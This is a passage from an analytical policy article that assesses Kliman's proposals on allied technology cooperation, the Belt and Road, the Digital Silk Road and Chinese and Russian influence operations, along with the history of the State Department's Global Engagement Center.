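Licensing for military exports came closer to the bargain Kliman and his colleagues had proposed. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover American weapons, their components, the technical knowledge behind them and related services. A foreign company that lets Americans improve its product may then need Washington's permission to sell it. Kliman and his colleagues wanted an "ITAR Free Zone", in which allies that met set standards for protecting such goods could trade them with the United States and one another without licenses.

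Australia and Britain have had a broad exemption of this kind since September 2024. They are America's partners in AUKUS, a 2021 pact on nuclear-powered submarines and other military technology. The State Department first had to judge their export controls comparable to its own, and Australia tightened its law to qualify. The exemption excludes a list of sensitive technologies and does not cover Japan, Israel or Norway. Washington had already signed treaties with both countries in 2007 to ease the same trade.

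Congress has placed the Five Eyes countries in a common legal framework for defense production. The United States Studies Centre's *The once and future US National Technology and Industrial Base* describes this framework as one of the most readily available but least used ways to bring the allies' industries together.

Kliman had argued since May 2018 that the Defense Innovation Unit, originally called DIUx, should work abroad. In the United States Studies Centre's *Now is the time to take DIUx global*, he and Thomas-Noone suggested roadshows in allied countries, overseas offices and jointly financed funds for shared problems. The unit was then bringing in a British liaison officer but worked almost entirely with domestic companies. The 2020 report repeated the advice, proposing that the unit start with roadshows and eventually open permanent offices.

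The unit has since done more with foreign partners. In 2023 it began a program with India's defense innovation agency to connect startups in the two countries, and in 2024 it ran the American side of an AUKUS contest for electronic warfare technology. The contest resembles the prize competition that Thomas-Noone and Kliman had proposed for the Five Eyes, but governments often run such contests and could easily have come up with the idea on their own. Kliman's direct link to this work is his active duty with the unit in 2025. The German Marshall Fund does not name a particular result.

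### A network or a club

Two proposals later in 2020, neither by Kliman, called for something more formal. In *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), published in Foreign Affairs, Jared Cohen, who ran a technology unit at Google, and Richard Fontaine called for a group of 12 leading democracies, the "T-12", to coordinate technology policy. Their list did not include the Netherlands, although no plan for chip equipment could work without it. Eight days later, CNAS's *Common Code* (2020) proposed a group of 10 countries, including the Netherlands, that would make decisions by consensus, with the European Union as a non-voting member.

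In the alliance innovation base, by contrast, membership depends on the task. Japan and the Netherlands would matter for chip machines, Australia and Norway for test ranges, and the United States would not need to belong to every group. A country that disliked one project could join another. But without a central body, no one would be responsible for noticing that projects overlapped or that an important one had no members.

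The two approaches overlap. *Common Code* also recommends an informal network without a treaty, and Kliman and his colleagues thought their arrangements might one day become a "technology alliance".

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, doubted in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise* that a club of 10 or 12 countries was the right approach. He wrote that it would leave out countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, whose choices would help or hinder China in their own regions. He also thought the agenda was too broad, and noted that Europe and the United States disagreed about privacy and regulation. He preferred a larger, looser coalition.

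Feldstein's objection applies to only part of Kliman's design. Three countries can restrict exports of chipmaking machines without help from Brazil or Kenya, and Feldstein accepted that a group focused on security could coordinate such controls. But Kliman and his colleagues also wanted to develop alternatives to Huawei's 5G equipment, which would need customers as well as inventors. Their proposed community has flexible membership but is only for allies, so it would exclude Indonesia, which Kliman had named a global swing state eight years earlier.

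### Allied trust in 2026

Kliman made this case when many American officials already saw allies as a burden, and relations have worsened since. Chatham House's *Trump's treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026) described the alliances in May as under "enormous strain". They would still be useful. *Meeting China's Tech Challenge*, from CEPA, a Washington institute that works on Europe, points out that Europe needs American and British chip designs, while the United States needs European machines to print them.

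U.S. policy toward China has also been unsteady. According to DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, the United States extended its export restrictions to thousands more Chinese firms in the fall of 2025. President Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on October 30 to step back from that round of measures. The German Marshall Fund's *A Year of GMF Technology in Review* also reports that the United States retreated on AI chip controls that year. These reversals did not end the controls on chipmaking equipment, but they give allies a new reason to hesitate. A government that gives up sales to China at Washington's request may later see Washington lift its own restrictions as part of a deal with Beijing. Kliman and his colleagues' proposals did much less to address allies' doubts about the United States than their doubts about the threat from China.

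The United States still works with other countries in groups. CEPA's *On Tech, the West Drifts Apart While China Sprints Ahead* praises one of these, Pax Silica, which Washington started in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. Japan, Australia and Israel joined at the start. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, joined in January 2026.

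## China's infrastructure, digital and information activities abroad

Kliman began writing at CNAS in late 2017 about what Chinese companies were building in other countries, at first mostly ports, dams and railways and then increasingly phone networks and surveillance cameras. By 2020 he had moved on to online propaganda, which he later worked on at the State Department.

### Grading the Belt and Road

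Xi Jinping announced the Belt and Road Initiative in 2013. It covers railways, ports, pipelines, power plants and telecoms networks that Chinese companies build abroad, usually with loans from Chinese state banks. In 2019, estimates of its total cost ranged from roughly $330 billion to $1 trillion.

Kliman's view of the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) hardened quickly. In January 2018 he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study how economic relations with China affect American security. In *The Geostrategic and Military Drivers and Implications of BRI* (2018), he traced the program mainly to China's excess industrial capacity and the poverty of some of its regions. He said that some Chinese loans were predatory while others would meet international standards, and he advised Washington not to oppose the program as a whole. The United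 States had tried that with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a lender that China founded, and failed because countries wanted the money. His main military example was Djibouti, where China built a commercial port and then got permission for a base less than 10 miles from an American one.

That September, he and his CNAS colleague Abigail Grace placed the program within a wider contest over the international order and called it a strategy that Washington had to address (Kliman and Grace, *Power Play*, 2018). In June 2019 he told a Senate subcommittee that the Belt and Road was "largely antithetical to American interests and values" and dismissed Xi's recent promises of reform as mostly public relations (*China's Power Play*, CNAS, 2019). His advice changed less than his tone, and he still wanted Washington to offer other countries an alternative, since few would refuse Chinese money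 without one.

Two months before the Senate hearing, Kliman, Doshi and colleagues (2019), in *Grading China's Belt and Road*, had judged ten lesser-known projects by seven criteria. Each criterion that a project failed counted as one "challenge". The scores ran from three, for a port terminal in Haifa, Israel, to seven, for the port of Kyaukpyu in Burma. The Coca Codo Sinclair dam in Ecuador scored six:

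| Criterion | Question | Evidence on the dam | Challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Will China own, lease or operate the project for many years? | Sinohydro, a Chinese state company, held 89 percent of the joint venture that won the contract | Yes |
| Transparency | Are the bidding and terms clear? | The loan required a Chinese general contractor, which ruled out open bidding | Yes |
| Finance | Can the country afford it? | A $1.7 billion loan at 7 percent interest; the cost rose to $2.8 billion | Yes |
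| Local benefit | Do local people gain work, skills or services? | Workers filed 26 complaints; the dam was "essentially inoperable" | Yes |
| Geopolitics | Does it expose networks or draw the country into great-power rivalry? | No sign of either | No |
| Environment | Did planners study and limit the damage? | They ignored earlier studies that warned of a nearby volcano | Yes |
| Corruption | Is bribery likely or alleged? | Ecuador was investigating a former vice president | Yes |

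Two of the six marks look wrong. Sinohydro's 89 percent was a share in the venture that built the dam, while Ecuador's state power company owns and runs it, so the figure is not evidence on the question of sovereignty. The dam was also operable, despite having thousands of cracks and often running well below capacity. It had been generating power since 2016 and has supplied a large part of Ecuador's electricity. The mark for corruption has held up better. In 2023 Ecuadorian prosecutors charged former president Lenín Moreno and others over alleged bribes from Sinohydro, which Moreno denies.

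The scoring has other weaknesses. A project gets the corruption mark if its host country ranks badly on an international bribery index, even if there is no evidence against the project. Kliman and his colleagues count no challenge when information is missing, so secrecy can improve a project's score on everything except transparency. They chose the ten projects for variety and did not grade any Japanese or Western ones for comparison. The State Department paid for the research while it was trying to persuade countries to be wary of the Belt and Road. The seven questions are still sensible for a government to ask before it signs a contract, but the totals provide little evidence on whether Chinese projects are worse than others.

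Kliman and his co-authors repeated the common account that Sri Lanka could not repay its Chinese loans and had to give China a 99-year lease on Hambantota port. Sri Lanka did grant the lease, but China did not cancel the loans in exchange. A Chinese company paid about $1.1 billion for the lease, and Sri Lanka added the money to its foreign reserves at a time when it had large debts to other lenders. It still owed the money it had borrowed for the port. It is worrying that a government short of cash gave up control of a port, but this is weak evidence that China lends in order to seize assets.

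### Surveillance technology and the Digital Silk Road

One of the ten projects was a facial recognition system in Zimbabwe, which signed an agreement with the Chinese startup CloudWalk in March 2018. CloudWalk wanted the country's facial data sent to China to improve its software. Kliman increasingly saw such projects, which Beijing calls the Digital Silk Road, as the most important part of the program.

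In CNAS's video *The Low Road* (2019), Kliman, Ely Ratner and Kara Frederick, another CNAS researcher, explain how Chinese technology helps governments watch their citizens and limit dissent, which they call "high-tech illiberalism". Kliman had given the Senate a fuller version of the argument that June. China supplies equipment, money and training together, which makes repression cheaper and easier to learn. CNAS's *Why the United States Needs a Digital Development Fund* (2019) separates the effects by type of government: strong autocracies can watch people more closely at lower cost, fragile dictatorships that would otherwise fall may survive, and weak democracies are tempted to start monitoring and censoring.

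The commercial worries were that Chinese companies could set technical standards that favored their own products and that data from abroad could help China's AI industry. The military worry was that American forces might be unable to share information safely with a partner that used Chinese networks, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services.

Later evidence supports the claim about exports more firmly than the claim about their effects. CSIS's *How Civil Society Exposes the Human Rights Risks* cites a survey of 100 countries in which 83 percent had Chinese telecoms infrastructure and 42 percent had received biometric surveillance technology from China. Neither figure measures how governments used the equipment. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* describes stronger evidence, a leak from the Chinese company Geedge Networks. Geedge's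 customers in Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan use its systems to filter content and block the private connections people use to evade censorship. In Myanmar the equipment can reportedly monitor 81 million connections at once.

Domestic politics seems to matter more than the technology. In *Infrastructures of Control*, a thesis on Ecuador and Zimbabwe, Bartelt (2026) found that Chinese exports increased both states' capacity for repression, but that political conditions at home mainly determined how they used it. Ecuador, the more stable democracy, resisted long-term authoritarian influence better. Two countries are too few to be conclusive, but the finding fits Kliman's argument about dictatorships better than his fear for democracies.

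His main remedy was funding, and in 2018 he suggested that the United States set up a Digital Development Bank with its allies. In a commentary the next April, Kliman (2019) called for an American fund instead, and CNAS set out the details that October. A new agency would give lines of credit to American companies, and to some allied companies in fields such as 5G where the allied companies had better technology. CNAS advised presenting the fund as help with economic growth, because many developing countries would avoid anything openly anti-Chinese. Congress did not create the agency. In 2025 CNAS was still seeking a "compelling and coherent alternative" in *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, which drew on studies of Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

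### Chinese and Russian influence campaigns

In CNAS's *Dangerous Synergies* (2020), Kliman, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Kristine Lee, Joshua Fitt and Carisa Nietsche examined digital influence operations, which are online campaigns by a state to change what people in another country believe or do. They argued that Chinese and Russian campaigns do more damage together than either would alone, even if nobody plans the combined effect.

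They described three ways this could happen. Russia spreads distrust of elected governments, which may make people more receptive to China's claim that autocracy works better. The two countries' media and diplomats repeat each other's stories. Early in the pandemic, for example, both spread suggestions that the coronavirus came from the United States. At the United Nations, the two governments push together for rules that give governments more control over the internet. A 2019 resolution led by Russia and backed by China resulted in a UN cybercrime treaty five years later, though Western governments won some safeguards in the text.

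Kliman and his co-authors acknowledged that there was "no concrete evidence" that Beijing and Moscow explicitly coordinated their information operations. They also wrote of growing evidence that the two were "enhancing their coordination". These statements are hard to reconcile unless "coordination" includes looser forms of cooperation.

Evidence of looser cooperation has since come out. Recordings and documents that Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty published in 2023 showed Chinese and Russian internet regulators meeting in 2017 and 2019 to compare censorship methods and ask each other to block material. Another leak revealed a 2021 agreement between the two governments to exchange news content, and their state media signed further agreements in 2025. But American intelligence officials saw separate campaigns in the 2024 US elections, with Russia favoring Donald Trump and China staying out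 of the presidential race while working against some candidates for Congress. CNAS was right to expect closer ties between censors and broadcasters, though in 2026 there was still little public evidence that the two states plan covert campaigns together.

CNAS grouped its recommendations into four lines of response:

- make people harder to mislead, for example with tax rebates for adults who take a course in digital literacy, and require social media companies to label content from state-backed sources;
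- get democracies to share intelligence about campaigns and act together in international organizations;
- support reliable news, including independent Chinese- and Russian-language media and American media companies in poorer countries;
- deter the worst campaigns by threatening costs, such as publishing facts about official corruption inside China and Russia.

The first line also included money for research into whether online interference changes what people in democracies think, which CNAS called a "critical knowledge gap". That gap weakens the main claim, because we can't know that two campaigns do more harm together without knowing how much one changes opinion. Gregory Eady and colleagues later studied Americans who had seen Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 and found no measurable change in their attitudes or votes. The study covered one campaign on one platform, but it is a reason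 to be cautious about treating views and followers as evidence of influence.

### The State Department's 2023 report

On September 28, 2023, the Global Engagement Center (GEC) released a 58-page report covering many of the same subjects, according to The Washington Times (2023). President Obama had created the GEC in 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda, and Congress soon extended its work to propaganda by foreign states. Kliman very probably headed the GEC's China Division when the report came out, though CSIS does not call him the report's author.

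In *How the People's Republic of China Seeks to Reshape the Global Information* (2023), the Global Engagement Center estimated that China spends billions of dollars a year on information manipulation abroad, a term that covers propaganda, disinformation and censorship. It divided these activities into five elements:

- Propaganda and censorship. In 2021 almost 100 online influencers were spreading official Chinese messages in at least two dozen languages to more than 11 million followers, according to the GEC figures that TRT World reported.
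- Digital authoritarianism. The GEC cited a Lithuanian finding that phones from the Chinese company Xiaomi could censor at least 449 phrases.
- International organizations and partnerships with individual governments. Kliman had told the Senate in 2019 that at least 25 UN agencies had signed agreements or started research projects with China on the Belt and Road.
- Rewards and pressure. When the clothing chain H&M expressed concern about forced labor in Xinjiang, Chinese shopping sites removed its products, and its sales in China fell by about a quarter in the spring of 2021.
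- Control of Chinese-language media. In January 2022 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, lost a WeChat account with 76,000 followers to a Chinese company. WeChat's owner called it a dispute over who owned the account.

In his interview with CSIS the next month, Kliman discussed the five elements, stressed China's ambition to control the global flow of information, and described how the United States was working with allies to counter it.

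Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Xiaomi had switched off the censorship function on phones for Europe, though the Lithuanians said the company could turn it on remotely. Germany's cybersecurity agency examined the phones and found nothing that called for further action. James Rubin, who led the GEC, told reporters that Xinhua, China's state news agency, was "largely accurate". According to Radio Free Asia's *US diplomat*, he objected that Xinhua covers every American problem and only good news from China, and that some newspapers get it free on condition that they use no other agency. Such contracts can distort a small country's news without false stories, but that is very different from disinformation.

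The GEC was more careful about the effects of Chinese propaganda and censorship. It said they had brought "mixed results" and met major setbacks in democracies, often because local journalists and civic groups pushed back. Its most alarming passages describe what could happen if nobody resists, including China using AI and data from around the world to target foreign audiences precisely.

China's foreign ministry replied on September 30 that the report was itself disinformation and called the United States an "empire of lies", but did not answer the report's examples one by one. The reply fits a long-held view in Beijing. In *China's External Propaganda Activities* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission writes that China's leaders believe Western countries unfairly smear China and spread subversive ideas among its people. The Pentagon had also given Beijing an example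 to support its charge by using fake social media accounts in the Philippines during the pandemic to cast doubt on China's vaccine.

### The censorship dispute and the GEC's closure

The more damaging criticism of the GEC came from Americans, mostly conservatives, who said it encouraged censorship at home. It had given $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rates news sites so advertisers can avoid the risky ones. In December 2022 the group listed ten American outlets, most of them conservative, as the riskiest. Two of them, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department a year later with the state of Texas.

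The GEC replied that it worked only on foreign propaganda and that its money had paid for the group's overseas work on other languages. That may be true, but the grant still helped an organization whose ratings could cost American publishers income.

Critics also pointed to the GEC's work on China. In 2020, before Kliman joined, the GEC gave Twitter a list of more than 5,000 accounts that it linked to Chinese manipulation. Twitter's first check found that the list included journalists, charities and government bodies. The list was careless work on a sensitive subject, but it does not prove that the GEC tried to silence Americans. In 2023, a federal appeals court in a wider case about government pressure on social media companies found no sign that State Department officials had flagged specific content for censorship.

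Congress had set an end date for the GEC, and Republicans blocked an extension. It closed on December 23, 2024, when it had about 120 staff and a budget of roughly $61 million. The Biden administration moved some of its work to a smaller office in the State Department. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025, saying it had spent millions of dollars to silence Americans.

The US government still calls foreign propaganda a threat. The Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* quotes the National Security Strategy of November 2025, which promises to protect the country from "propaganda, influence operations, and other forms of cultural subversion". But the administration has dismantled much of the government's capacity to counter it. In February 2025 it disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and the next month it moved to cut off money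 for Radio Free Asia, which broadcasts to audiences in China. That September it ended agreements on information manipulation that the Biden administration had signed with European and African governments.

In 2019 Kliman asked Congress for a modern version of the U.S. Information Agency, the Cold War office that explained American policy to foreign audiences. Rubin later called the agency's closure in the 1990s a mistake. By contrast, the State Department now puts much of its effort in this field into opposing what it regards as foreign censorship of Americans. In December 2025 it barred Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, from entering the United States.
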